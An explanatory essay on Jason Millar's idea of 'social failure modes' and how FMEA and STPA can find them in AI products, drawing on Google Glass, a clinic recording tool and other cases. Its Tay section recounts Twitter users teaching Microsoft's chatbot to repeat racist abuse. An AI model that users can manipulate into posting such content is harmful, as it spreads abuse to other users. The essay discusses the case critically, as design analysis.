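# Jason Millar's concept of social failure modes in AI and engineering

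## What a social failure is

A social failure occurs when a technology breaks because its design does not fit the people and setting it is introduced to. A device can be broken in this way even if every part does what the engineers specified. Jason Millar, an engineer and philosopher at the University of Ottawa, put the idea forward in "Social Failure Modes in Technology and the Ethics of AI: An Engineering Perspective", chapter 23 of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), edited by Dubber, Pasquale and Das.

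Millar writes for engineers, who have long had methods for finding mechanical and electrical defects before a product ships. He wants them to look for social defects too, so he defines social failure and classifies its causes. He hopes that engineers who know these causes will judge a product's social and ethical implications more fully, during design or after release, and that fewer or milder failures will reach the public.

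Millar trained as an engineer before he turned to philosophy. The biographical note in Millar and Hepner (2023), *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, lists a Canada Research Chair in the ethical engineering of robotics and AI, a teaching post in Ottawa's engineering faculty and a cross-appointment in philosophy. His 2015 article "Technology as Moral Proxy" denies that technology is morally neutral. According to a summary in C4E Journal, published by the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics, the article argues that an artefact can act as its user's proxy in answering a moral question, which ties the designer morally to the user. The 2020 chapter uses the everyday engineering terms "defect", "failure" and "failure mode" to discuss the designer's responsibility.

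### What broke at Quebec

Millar's chapter opens at Quebec City, where the unfinished Quebec Bridge fell into the St. Lawrence River on 29 August 1907, killing seventy-five workers. The lower chords of the south anchor arm, the steel members that carried compression along the bottom of the truss, had buckled near the main pier. The designers had underestimated the bridge's own weight and never properly revised their estimate after lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. A royal commission found the steel and workmanship good and the design at fault. In a 2006 study listed in C4E Journal's annotated bibliography for Millar's chapter, Pearson and Delatte also attribute the collapse mainly to improper design by the consulting engineer.

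Engineers need to distinguish between a failure, a defect and a failure mode, which ordinary speech runs together. Here, the failure was the fall of the bridge, the defect was a set of chords too weak for their load, and the failure mode was buckling. A failure mode is a particular way in which something can fail. Engineers name failure modes so that they can look for them in advance, for example by checking whether a member of the next bridge could buckle, and under what load. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) defines a failure mode as the mechanism by which a function or a step in a process can go wrong. The definition comes from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a method that lists how each function can fail, with causes and effects.

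Millar uses the term a little differently, which can confuse someone who moves between his chapter and an FMEA worksheet. He defines social failure modes as the underlying causes of social failures. In FMEA, a mode is the way something fails, and its cause is a separate entry. At Quebec, buckling would be listed as the mode and the uncorrected weight estimate as the cause.

The steelworks made good parts for the Quebec bridge, following the drawings, but the bridge still fell. Engineers therefore already accept that something can match its specification and still be defective if the specification is wrong. Millar extends this to specifications that are wrong about people.

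### The definition, taken apart

Millar writes that artefacts can "break as a result of social defects not fully accounted for in their design". Failures that result from such defects are social failures. The wording repeats his preceding description of physical failure, except that "social" replaces "mechanical, electrical, or other physical".

To illustrate the definition, suppose a hospital puts a voice assistant beside every bed so that patients can ask for their test results. The assistant interprets the question correctly, finds the right record and reads it out clearly, so it meets its specification. But on a ward with four beds, three strangers also hear the diagnosis. Patients stop asking for their results, and the nurses unplug the assistants.

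"Break" is the word most open to dispute. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024), a systematic review, reserves "failure" for a system that should do x but does y instead, or does nothing. If the system does x but doing x is undesirable in some way, the review calls that a disadvantage. By this standard, the ward assistant has not failed. The distinction affects what gets studied, since the review examines failures and leaves disadvantages to later work. A company could easily do something similar, delaying a release because of a failure but only recording a disadvantage in the notes.

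The narrower definition has the advantage that one can settle whether a system failed by comparing what it did with x. Under Millar's definition, somebody has to judge whether the device fits its setting, and a critic could call any unwelcome product broken. But the comparison is only as good as the statement of x. If x is "read the result aloud", the ward assistant succeeds, but if x is "tell the patient the result" as a considerate nurse would, it fails whenever someone else is listening. The designers usually write x, and a social defect is likely to be something they left out. Millar's broader use seems better for finding such omissions, provided that the analyst states what the device was supposed to achieve, and for whom, before calling it broken.

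The phrase "as a result of" makes the definition causal, so harm to people counts as a social failure only if it comes from a social defect. If the assistant had read out another patient's results because it misheard a name, the first thing to repair would be its speech recognition. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars, the press and policymakers skip this question and go straight to ethical ones. Their warning applies to Millar's concept too, because an analyst who starts from norms and values may write a subtle account of a product that does not function. Testing the function first is therefore sensible, although a product can have both kinds of defect.

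The causal wording also separates a social failure from a physical failure with social causes further back. Kroll (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argues that people knew of the hazards behind past disasters well beforehand and did not act on them for structural, political and economic reasons. Quebec fits this pattern, since engineers on the site noticed bends in the chords in the weeks before the collapse, and work went on while they argued about what the bends meant. Poor communication and misplaced deference contributed to the workers' deaths, but the bridge broke because steel buckled under a load, which makes it a physical failure in Millar's terms. The ward assistant's failure involves no such physical breakage and lies in how the machine and the ward fit together.

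A "social defect" is a flaw in how a design fits the social setting it enters. Often the misfit involves a social norm, a group's shared expectation about how people should behave. C4E Journal lists the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) among the works for the chapter, and notes that her definition of social norms makes it possible to ask what it would mean to design a norm into an artefact. The assistant has such a defect because it is designed as if test results may be spoken aloud at the bedside, while the people on the ward expect privacy. The same machine would not have this defect in a single room, even with its code unchanged, so inspecting the machine alone could not have revealed it.

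Shalaleh Rismani, an engineering researcher at McGill University who has built on the concept, credits Millar with coining "Social Failure Modes" in a talk abstract, *How Do AI Systems "break" Socially and Ethically*. Other writers use similar terms more broadly, so a list of "sociotechnical failure modes" can't serve as a list of social ones. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey study, uses "sociotechnical failure modes" for any way in which a technical system, its creators or users, or the societal structures around it bring risk or harm to stakeholders. Its fourteen modes include hallucination, where a system presents false claims as fact, and the high cost of training and running a model. Another, "failure to comply with contextual norms", sounds very close to Millar's concept but is explained as a failure to meet user expectations. The examples given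 are gibberish and parroting, which are faults in the output that a developer could see without knowing anything about the setting.

The definition's last words, "not fully accounted for in their design", place the omission with the designers. The word "fully" allows for partial attention. The makers of the assistant may have thought about privacy and added a volume control, but still not have thought about it enough. The wording does not settle whether the definition covers a hazard that the designers knew about and left alone, as in Kroll's disasters. A reasonable reading is that a design accounts for a hazard only when something in the device, or in the conditions of its use, addresses it. Recording a concern in a memo would not be enough. Deliberate harm is harder to fit in. If a firm builds a device to spy on its users, and the device does so, the designers have fully accounted for that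 effect, so "defect" may be the wrong word for what is plainly wrong with the product.

Engineers could calculate the weight of the Quebec Bridge before construction began, but social expectations may form only once people encounter a device. Kudina and Verbeek, in a 2019 study that C4E Journal also lists, examined how the meaning of privacy in online discussions changed after Google Glass, Google's head-worn computer, came into limited use. Designers can hardly account for an expectation that does not exist yet. This limits what anyone can find before release, and is a good reason for engineers to keep looking afterwards, as Millar wants.

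### Who decides whether it works

All of this assumes that people can tell a working device from a broken one, as they could with the bridge. The line is often less clear, as the Zimbabwe bush pump shows. Villagers use this hand pump to draw drinking water from a well. Marianne de Laet and Annemarie Mol, two scholars of science and technology, published a study of it in 2000, and the handbook's index lists them on pages 449 to 451, within Millar's discussion of failure modes.

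In one sense, the pump works if water comes up when someone moves the lever. But it is also meant to protect health, which requires clean water. That depends on things beyond the pumping mechanism, such as a concrete apron that keeps dirty water from running back into the well, so a pump can deliver water and still fail as a health measure. The pump also depends on a community. Villagers help to drill the hole and have to look after the pump together once the installers have left. If no group takes charge of it, repairs stop and the pump eventually stops giving water. De Laet and Mol also describe pumps that kept giving water with bolts missing, though an inspector checking them against a parts list would have had to call them defective. They conclude that whether such a device works is a matter of degree and depends on several standards at once.

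Their study strongly supports the weaker half of Millar's thesis, that whether an artefact works depends partly on what people need from it and do with it. Testing the mechanism alone therefore can't fully establish whether the artefact works. It does not follow that an artefact has failed whenever it disappoints someone's expectations. Someone still has to argue for the standard used to judge it, and in the villages there were good arguments because dirty water makes people ill.

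The early history of the bicycle shows why a design's loss of popularity is not enough to establish a social failure. *Technology in Society*, a textbook chapter, retells the account by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. One early design, used by athletes, had a high front wheel that made it fast but unstable. Another had a smaller front wheel, which made it slower but more stable. The high-wheeler eventually disappeared, and according to the textbook, society rather than the designers found it unnecessary. This is good evidence that users help decide which designs survive. But the high-wheeler did what athletes wanted, and a product can disappear simply because people prefer another, so its disappearance is poor evidence that it was broken. Showing a social failure requires identifying the defect, the people whose needs or norms the design misjudged, and how that misjudgement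 stopped the product from doing its job.

Physical and social failures therefore call for different evidence. When a bridge collapses, it fails for everyone, and an engineer can test a bridge chord in a laboratory far from the site. A device can fail socially for one group and work well for another, so the test has to include the people concerned, in a setting like the one where they will encounter the device. The repairs also differ. The remedy at Quebec was stronger steel, while on the hospital ward it might be an earpiece, a screen, a different room or a decision to leave the task to nurses. Only some of these are changes to the machine.

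No one has measured well how often AI systems fail in this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines a set of real cases and concludes that the reported causes were hardly ever a technological malfunction. More often, they were poor interactions between the system, its users and other stakeholders. This seems to conflict with the work of Raji and colleagues, who describe many systems that do not function. But both works rely on selected cases, so neither can be used to estimate a rate.

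Public records are also a weak basis for sorting the cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which derives failure modes from incident reports, reports that public data did not allow it to examine a system's specific components or functions. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a system did what its makers specified. The engineers for whom Millar wrote are best placed to find out, because they have the specification.

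## The kinds of social failure and how to recognise them

Millar's chapter includes a taxonomy of social failure modes to help engineers look for social defects in advance. The index of the handbook edited by Dubber and colleagues lists the discussion of failure modes on pages 448 to 456.

Millar mentions his taxonomy of social failure modes in the chapter's abstract but does not list its categories. They are also missing from the index, C4E Journal's reading list for the chapter and the abstract of Rismani's talk, so anyone who needs them has to take them from the chapter itself. The University of Toronto also lists a 2019 talk by Millar, "Social Failure Modes in Technology – Implications for AI", which may cover them. A list pieced together from his examples would be guesswork and should not be cited as Millar's.

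Millar's list is clearly a list of causes. Most taxonomies of AI risk and harm do not address how the harms come about, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. For the voice assistant on the hospital ward, a list of harms would include "loss of privacy", which tells an engineer what to worry about but not where to look for the cause. A list of causes would point to the decision to have the machine speak aloud on a shared ward. Much of the chapter's reading list concerns social norms and how designers build them into things, which also shows where Millar looks for such causes.

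### How a norm gets into an object

Bicchieri's account of norms is useful to an engineer because it breaks a norm into beliefs that one can ask people about. In *The Grammar of Society*, she holds that a social norm exists in a group when enough members know a rule for some type of situation and prefer to follow it if they believe two things. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't.

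Keeping one's phone silent at a funeral is a norm in this sense. Driving on the right is closer to a convention, which people follow because it suits them to do what everyone else does, whether or not anyone would disapprove if they didn't. A navigation app that sent French drivers down the left side of the road would be dangerous but not rude. If a phone assistant starts talking during a eulogy, the other mourners glare at its owner. Sanctions like this glare are a good sign of a social defect because an observer can see them even when nobody present could state the rule.

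In a 1992 essay (see the reading list), the sociologist Madeleine Akrich argues that designers imagine who will use an object and how, and then build it to suit those people. The object works like a film script, with parts for people to play. In one of her examples, French designers made a solar lighting kit for use in poorer countries, with non-standard plugs and wires of fixed length so that untrained people would not tamper with it. These choices also made it hard for users to fit the kit to their own rooms or have a local electrician adapt it, which was much the same effect as a written instruction not to call one.

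Designers can write a norm into a script on purpose or without noticing. A car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt deliberately enforces a rule that a passenger might otherwise have had to enforce by nagging. The ward assistant's script unintentionally makes the three other patients an audience, because it has the patient ask a question and hear the answer aloud. The conflict with the ward's expectations is fairly easy to see once an engineer has written out the script with everyone in it, including people who never touch the device, but much harder to see in a specification that mentions only the user and the machine.

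A script can accommodate local expectations too. Spinuzzi (2005), summarising de Laet and Mol's *The Zimbabwe Bush pump* (2000), notes that the pump's documentation stresses that installers should consult local water diviners before choosing where to drill. Villagers are presumably more likely to look after a pump if they had a say in where it went, even though a hydrologist may doubt that diviners can find water. The designers dealt with this social matter in the instructions, without changing the pump.

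A rough way to tell a breach of a social norm from poor usability is to ask whether the problem would remain if nobody else were present. Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* describes doors, sinks and coffee pots that people cannot work out how to use. Someone who pulls a door that needs pushing would do the same in an empty building, so the problem is poor usability. The ward assistant causes trouble only when other people are with the patient, which suggests a breach of a norm. Millar may count some usability problems as social failures too, since a design that ignores human psychology also fits badly with the people it is meant for.

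### Google Glass

Google began selling Glass to selected testers in 2013 for $1,500. It was a small computer on an eyeglass frame, with a display above the right eye and a camera facing forward.

The camera upset an unspoken expectation that people can tell when they are being filmed. Someone filming with a phone usually holds it up, so the people in front of them can object, turn away or smile. A Glass wearer could film while appearing only to look at someone. The display lit up during recording, but it also lit up for other things, and a stranger across a bar could hardly tell the difference. David Pogue wrote in *Scientific American* that year that the biggest obstacle to acceptance was the smugness of wearers and "the deep discomfort of everyone who does not" wear the device.

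Bystanders sanctioned wearers by asking them to take Glass off and calling them "Glassholes", a word Google itself used in the etiquette advice it published in early 2014. The 5 Point Cafe, a bar in Seattle, announced a ban in March 2013, before most testers had their devices. American cinema owners banned Glass in 2014, but their ban is weaker evidence of a social norm because they were worried about piracy. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015.

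Glass may have failed because of its camera, but it was also expensive, its battery ran down quickly and many people could not see what it was for. Any of these problems might have been enough. Later sales give some support to the social explanation. Google sold a version to companies from 2017 to 2023, and workers wore it in factories and warehouses, where an employer set the rules and colleagues knew about the camera. This version had a green light that came on during video recording, so Google had evidently decided that bystanders needed a clearer signal. However, companies also cared less about the price and had specific jobs for the device, so the comparison does not isolate the social causes.

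By Millar's definition, the social defect of Google Glass was a camera that gave people too little warning in places where they expected to know if someone was filming them. This is an application of his definition, and Millar may classify the case differently. The reading list includes several works on Glass but does not connect it with a particular failure mode.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. The company wanted to study conversation and to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 with playful chat. Tay was supposed to improve by learning from the people who talked to it.

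Some users sent Tay racist and misogynistic remarks to teach it abuse, and found that it would repeat whatever they asked it to. Tay was soon posting such remarks to other users, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about sixteen hours. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, apologised two days after the release. He wrote that the team had built filters, run user studies and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this particular attack.

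In their 2017 paper "Why We Should Have Seen That Coming", Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky disagree that it was so hard to anticipate. They focus on what they call learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers decide how an ordinary program will respond, but if they release learning software to the public, they let strangers make part of that decision and cannot know in advance what the program will become. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky conclude that developers who do this take on ethical responsibilities beyond the usual ones.

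This is persuasive if one is careful about what Microsoft could have foreseen. It probably could not have predicted the exact messages, or which feature people would exploit first. But Twitter was already notorious for harassment in 2016, and a bot that repeated strangers' words in public was an obvious target. Microsoft's filters show that it expected some kind of abuse. It could therefore have released Tay to a small group first, switched off the repeating feature, or had people review what Tay learned before Tay used it.

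The best argument on Microsoft's side is XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that it had launched in China in 2014. By Lee's account, some 40 million people were using it, apparently without comparable trouble. This was real evidence that the technology worked, but poor evidence of how it would fare on Twitter, where the users were different, posts were public by default and no state censor discouraged people from posting extremist material. A bridge design that stands in one country will usually stand in another with similar ground and loads. Tay's designers seem to have assumed that a chatbot would transfer in the same way, even though a conversation depends largely on the people in it.

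Tay did much of what its designers intended, since it talked to people and learned to talk like them. The defect was in its script, which gave the public the role of friendly partners. Enough people refused that role to make the bot hostile to everyone else, and its posts then breached norms that most users shared. Millar discusses the case on pages 459 and 460, according to the index, but the index doesn't show how he classifies it either. This account is therefore based only on his definition.

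### Whether a social failure is an ethical one

A social failure can be morally trivial, even though both of these cases involve wrongs as well as misfits. Millar discusses the ethical side on pages 457 to 459, but his definition contains no moral term. Suppose a scheduling assistant addresses professors by their first names in a department where everyone uses titles. The professors find it impertinent and go back to email. The assistant has failed socially, but it would be odd to say that it wronged anyone.

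Technology can also be wrong even when it fits its setting well. China's social credit score, for example, is a patchwork of government and commercial schemes that rate people and firms on their conduct. Critics object to the surveillance and to penalties such as travel bans, which can be hard to appeal. Yet when the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users for a 2019 article, 80 percent approved of the schemes and 1 percent disapproved. Some respondents may have been cautious about criticising the state, and many knew little about the penalties. But if the approval was sincere, an analyst who asks only whether the schemes fit their users' expectations will find no social failure, however unjust the penalties are.

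One could reply that the analyst has asked the wrong people. Someone who cannot buy a train ticket because of a blacklist is also part of the setting, and may well say that the scheme misjudges what people are owed. Including such people will uncover some harms that satisfied users don't report, but not all, because people sometimes accept treatment that harms them, particularly if they have never known anything else.

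Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people respond to machines, used to tell how BMW had to recall a navigation system in Germany in the 1990s because its voice was female. Male drivers complained that they would not take directions from a woman. The system gave correct directions in a clear voice, but its design conflicted with an expectation that many of its users shared, and they rejected it. By Millar's definition this was a social failure, even though the drivers were the ones morally at fault.

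It seems better to use the definition descriptively, counting norms whether or not they deserve respect, and then ask separately whether the product should change. If only norms that deserve respect counted, the navigation system would have had no defect, and the problem would have been the customers' prejudice. Engineers would then have to settle the ethics before they could describe what had gone wrong, and a team that disapproved of a norm might not record it at all. BMW needed to know that drivers would object to a female voice, whatever it chose to do about it. A male voice would remove the misfit by giving in to the prejudice. The company could also have let drivers choose, or kept the voice and accepted some lost sales.

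The purpose of the norm connects the two questions. On the ward, the expectation of discretion protects patients from gossip and embarrassment, so breaching it harms them. The drivers' expectation protected only their pride. An analyst who finds a breach should therefore ask who would be worse off if the norm disappeared. People will often dispute the answer, but it gives the ethical argument a starting point.

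### When expectations change after release

All of this assumes that the norms stay stable long enough for someone to study them, but they may change, possibly because of the technology itself. *Sociotechnical Errors* (2025), an article on failures of this kind, cites Paolo Magaudda and Gabriele Balbi, who argue from years of communication research that ideas of success and failure are always changing along with the society that uses the media.

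The older form of the problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early in its development, but nobody knows then what its effects will be. By the time the effects are known, people and firms depend on the technology and it is difficult to change. Kudina and Verbeek add that a technology can change the values people use to judge it. With Google Glass, people were still working out what privacy meant once anyone's spectacles might contain a camera.

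Millar recommends looking for social defects after release as well as before. This deals with the lack of knowledge, but does less about the difficulty of changing a product. For example, a company may have sold a million cameras before it learns that bystanders hate them.

A small release partly solves both problems, and Kudina and Verbeek's study suggests why. They propose anticipating a technology's effects from what people say when they first meet it, which is less speculative than imagining scenarios about the distant future. Glass reached only a limited group of testers, but that was enough to bring out the objections while Google could still withdraw it fairly cheaply. Microsoft, by contrast, opened Tay to all of Twitter at once and had less than a day to learn from the reactions.

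A finding of social failure can also go out of date. By February 2025, the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica had sold two million pairs of the camera glasses it makes with Meta. These look like ordinary sunglasses and have a light that shows when they are recording. They may have been better received because of this design, because the public is more used to cameras, or both. Many people still object to them. But an engineer who rejected camera glasses today because of what happened in 2013 would be relying on evidence about a different device and public.

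## How to analyse an AI system for social failures

A design team that knows what can cause a social failure still needs a method for finding those causes in its own product. Engineers look for physical failures with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which dates from 1949 and is common in the car, medical and military industries. In 2021 Rismani and AJung Moon, also of McGill University, combined FMEA with Millar's definition in a conference paper, "How do AI systems fail socially?", and called the result a social FMEA.

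### The steps of an FMEA

An FMEA can cover a whole product, one component or a process such as assembly. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, followed the standard procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. List every function of the product, or every step of the process.
2. For each function, list the failure modes. The function may not happen at all, happen only in part, go too far or have a result that nobody intended.
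3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. List the controls, meaning the ways in which someone would notice the failure. Score detection from 1, for a failure that is almost sure to come to light, to 10, for one that will almost certainly go unnoticed.
6. Multiply the three scores. The product, between 1 and 1,000, is the risk priority number.
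7. Change the design, beginning with the failure modes that have the highest numbers, and score it again.

A high detection score means that a failure is hard to notice, which is easy to get backwards. In their 2022 interview study, Rismani and colleagues printed the scale in reverse, with 10 for the failures most likely to be noticed. A team that copies that version will rank hidden failures below obvious ones.

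### What changes for social failures

Rismani and Moon tried their version on COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. In an April 2022 talk on the method, Rismani still described her example as a simple proof of concept, so it is unclear how many social failures a social FMEA finds or misses.

Millar's definition mainly affects what the analyst writes in each column, so the arithmetic can stay the same. One reasonable way to apply the definition is to state in the function column what the product should achieve for people, as with the ward assistant. To find failure modes, the analyst can then write the script of an ordinary use and ask what everyone present expects at each point.

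Millar's social failure modes belong in the column for causes, despite their name. Each entry there should state a wrong assumption the designers made about people, such as "patients are alone when they ask".

Controls probably need the most rethinking, because people offended by a device may stop using it without saying why. The practitioners in the 2022 interviews knew of no rigorous way to find social risks after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. A social FMEA therefore needs controls that involve observing or questioning people where they use the product. The last step can include changes to the setting as well as the device.

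### A worked example

Suppose a clinic buys an AI tool that records medical consultations and writes a summary for the patient's file. The tool transcribes accurately and summarises well. But a patient notices halfway through her consultation that the tool is recording, and decides not to mention how much she drinks. The doctor then prescribes a drug that is dangerous with alcohol. The example and its scores are invented.

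| Worksheet entry | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Record the consultation, with the patient's agreement, for the summary | Same |
| Failure mode | Recording starts without clear agreement | Same |
| Effect | Patient withholds information and gets the wrong treatment | Same |
| Severity | 8 | 8 |
| Cause | Designers assumed that a notice in the waiting room was enough | Patient misunderstands the doctor's question |
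| Occurrence | 6 | 2 |
| Control | Patients' complaints | Visible recording light; log of each patient's answer |
| Detection | 7 | 3 |
| Risk priority number | 336 | 48 |

Occurrence starts at 6 because many patients never read the notice. Detection starts at 7 because a patient who withholds information is unlikely to complain, and the summary will look complete to anyone who checks it against the recording. The team then adds a light that shows when the tool is recording and has the doctor ask for consent at each visit. Severity stays at 8 because a patient who withholds information is in as much danger as before, but the other two scores fall, and the product drops from 8 × 6 × 7 = 336 to 8 × 2 × 3 = 48.

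The second number is only a forecast, and it may be too optimistic. A light that tells patients about the recording also keeps reminding them of it. Some will agree because it feels awkward to refuse a doctor, and then say less than they otherwise would. The redesign does more to address the lack of patient agreement than the loss of information patients withhold, so the worksheet needs another row for patients who agree reluctantly. The team could also have someone from outside the clinic ask patients afterwards whether they left anything out, and compare recorded visits with unrecorded ones.

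### Problems with the risk priority number

Multiplying the scores can give a grave harm the same result as a minor one. Suppose the tool also posts its summaries to the patient's online account, and a violent partner who knows the password reads that she has asked for help. The team might score this 9 × 2 × 4 = 72. The summaries might also include small talk, which some patients find mildly embarrassing, and the team might score this 3 × 6 × 4 = 72. A team that ranks failures by score would treat the two as equally urgent.

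The scores are rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the fall from 336 to 48 does not mean that the redesign removed six-sevenths of the risk. The car industry has partly abandoned the risk priority number for such reasons. In 2019, its American and German trade bodies published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the number with a table giving most weight to severity. A simpler precaution is to review every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number.

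Occurrence is especially hard to rate for social failures because there is often little to base the rating on. One research scientist in the 2022 interviews spoke of "deep uncertainty", in which nobody can say whether a risk is 10 or 90 percent likely. If the clinic's team can only place occurrence between 3 and 9, its first risk priority number could be anywhere from 168 to 504.

Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, object more generally to treating such risks as measurable probabilities. They studied a swarm of twenty small robots that engineers were developing to store and fetch belongings in a public cloakroom. They built scenarios rather than scoring failures, drawing on five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. They prefer to judge how plausible a scenario is, taking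 into account the strength of the evidence for it. Analysts using FMEA can apply this idea and keep their scores by recording the evidence beside each one, since "6, from interviews at two clinics" is much more useful to the next reader than "6".

### Who sets the scores

Engineers, doctors and patients may score the same failure very differently. If the doctors in the example rate the severity of unagreed recording at 4 and the patients rate it at 8, the average is 6, a score neither group gave, and the risk priority number falls from 336 to 252. It would be better to keep a separate row for each group so that readers can see the disagreement.

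Practitioners in the 2022 interviews worried about this. One said that a major challenge was who took part, and an ethicist said that her team had blind spots and could not speak for the rest of the world. Several wanted the effect column to state who suffers the effect. They were also unsure how far to protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society.

One of the sample worksheets in *Beyond the ML Model* shows why the effect column needs to include who is affected. The failure mode is that an artist using an image generator selects pictures that could harm an audience, but the listed effect is that the artist is dissatisfied with the images. Although the worksheet is only illustrative, a severity score for that row would measure the artist's dissatisfaction instead of the harm to the audience.

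Even the right people may hold incompatible norms. A sixteen-year-old may expect the doctor to keep a consultation private, while her father expects to read the summary. The worksheet can record both expectations, and the team can ask who would be worse off if it ignored each one, but multiplying scores will not settle which should prevail. Someone has to decide and give reasons. Kroll counts the traceability of requirements and responsibilities among the lessons AI developers have yet to learn from earlier disasters, which is a good reason to record who set each score and who decided what to do about it.

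An FMEA also cannot establish whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues argue that an analysis might make software that classifies people by gender marginally safer, but would not answer the objection that a machine should not do this at all. The clinic should therefore ask whether it needs recordings before asking how to make them acceptable.

### What STPA catches

An FMEA examines the parts of a product separately, so it can miss problems that arise between parts that all work. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the whole system. The analyst first lists the people with a stake in the system and what they could lose, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back. For each instruction in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too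 soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case could happen, without assigning scores.

In the clinic, a patient might tell the receptionist that she no longer agrees to be recorded. The receptionist correctly notes this in the booking system, but the recorder does not read the booking system and starts as usual. An FMEA could find this failure if someone thought to list "obey a refusal made at the front desk" as a function. In an STPA, the analyst has to draw the path from the patient's refusal to the recorder, so they would see that part of it is missing.

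Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI in *From Silos to Systems* because, they argue, current analyses look at components such as training data or models in isolation and so overlook hazards that come from interactions or from a company's development process. Social failures depend on how a device fits its surroundings, so STPA seems the more natural method for them. But STPA doesn't rank the hazards it finds, and it takes more effort to learn.

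### How the methods have fared

For the 2022 study, Rismani interviewed 30 people who managed, researched or assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. She spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then about ten minutes discussing it. Half the interviews began with FMEA and half with STPA, so that the order would not bias the answers.

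The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. They also noticed that FMEA has no systematic way of considering how people interact with a system, and doubted that either method would work well for a general-purpose model with no defined use. These were first impressions from people without safety engineering experience, and nobody had tried the methods on a real product. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, the profession Millar writes for.

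*Beyond the ML Model* goes further by carrying out the analyses. It applies FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and covers the preparation of its training data, its integration into a product and its use by a film-maker. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage. The researchers deliberately used both methods in their original forms, so the study did not test the social FMEA.

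FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe instructions across the three stages. The equal totals mean little because neither list was meant to be complete. At the data stage, FMEA produced 22 failure modes, of which 12 had clear social or ethical implications. One was that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, and the generator might then be unable to depict what artists from those groups asked for.

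STPA revealed the same problem with the filter, and also failures between teams. For instance, the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. At the integration stage, the product team might never see the results from the filter that checked finished images. The FMEA, which went through the filtering steps one by one, had no row for a late message between colleagues.

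This is decent evidence that both methods can find social problems and that they overlap but aren't interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that they find the problems that matter. The researchers did the scoring themselves, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis, and nobody checked the predictions against what later went wrong. A team with time for both methods might begin with STPA, as the researchers suggest, because relations between people and systems are often harder to change later than individual components.

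### Learning from incidents and from the public

A team can find failure modes it would not have thought of by reading incident reports. For the 2025 study *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University read reports of 499 incidents from two public databases and assigned each to one or more "sociotechnical failure modes". They worked backwards from reported harm, whereas an FMEA is meant to anticipate harm.

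Problems of use were the most common, with 301 assignments, against 118 for development and evaluation, 112 for design and 9 for release. Malicious use accounted for 198 of these 301. Much of this was deepfakes, and malicious use would count as a social failure in Millar's sense only where the designers had neglected a foreseeable abuse, as with Tay. "Undisclosed or unwelcome use", with 80, is closer to his concept. It covers the use of AI where people expect human skill, work or creativity, for example when students hand in generated essays.

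Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the system, which is a strong reason to include bystanders in the effect column. However, the incident counts should not go into the occurrence column. Newspapers readily cover deepfakes but rarely hear about a patient who kept quiet, so the databases are a poor guide to how often each failure happens.

Neither this 2025 study nor its 2026 successor, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, cites Millar. The 2025 study introduces "sociotechnical failure modes" as its own term and builds on the list of AI malfunctions by Raji and colleagues, and the 2026 study takes its categories from the 2025 one. The similar wording is therefore not evidence that Millar's idea influenced either study.

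The 2026 study is a survey of 960 people in the United States, nearly all of whom took it in August 2025. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Some read only what a person was using the chatbot for, then said what could go wrong. Their most common answers were poor output and false claims, at just over a quarter each. Few mentioned how developers collect and use data. The participants used AI more than most Americans do, so the general public may know even less about this.

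A clinic that asks patients about its recorder should therefore expect to hear about mistakes in the summary. It may hear little about what the supplier does with the recordings, so it will have to raise that subject itself. It should also describe a particular visit instead of asking about AI in general, because participants named a much wider range of risks once they had a scenario to consider.

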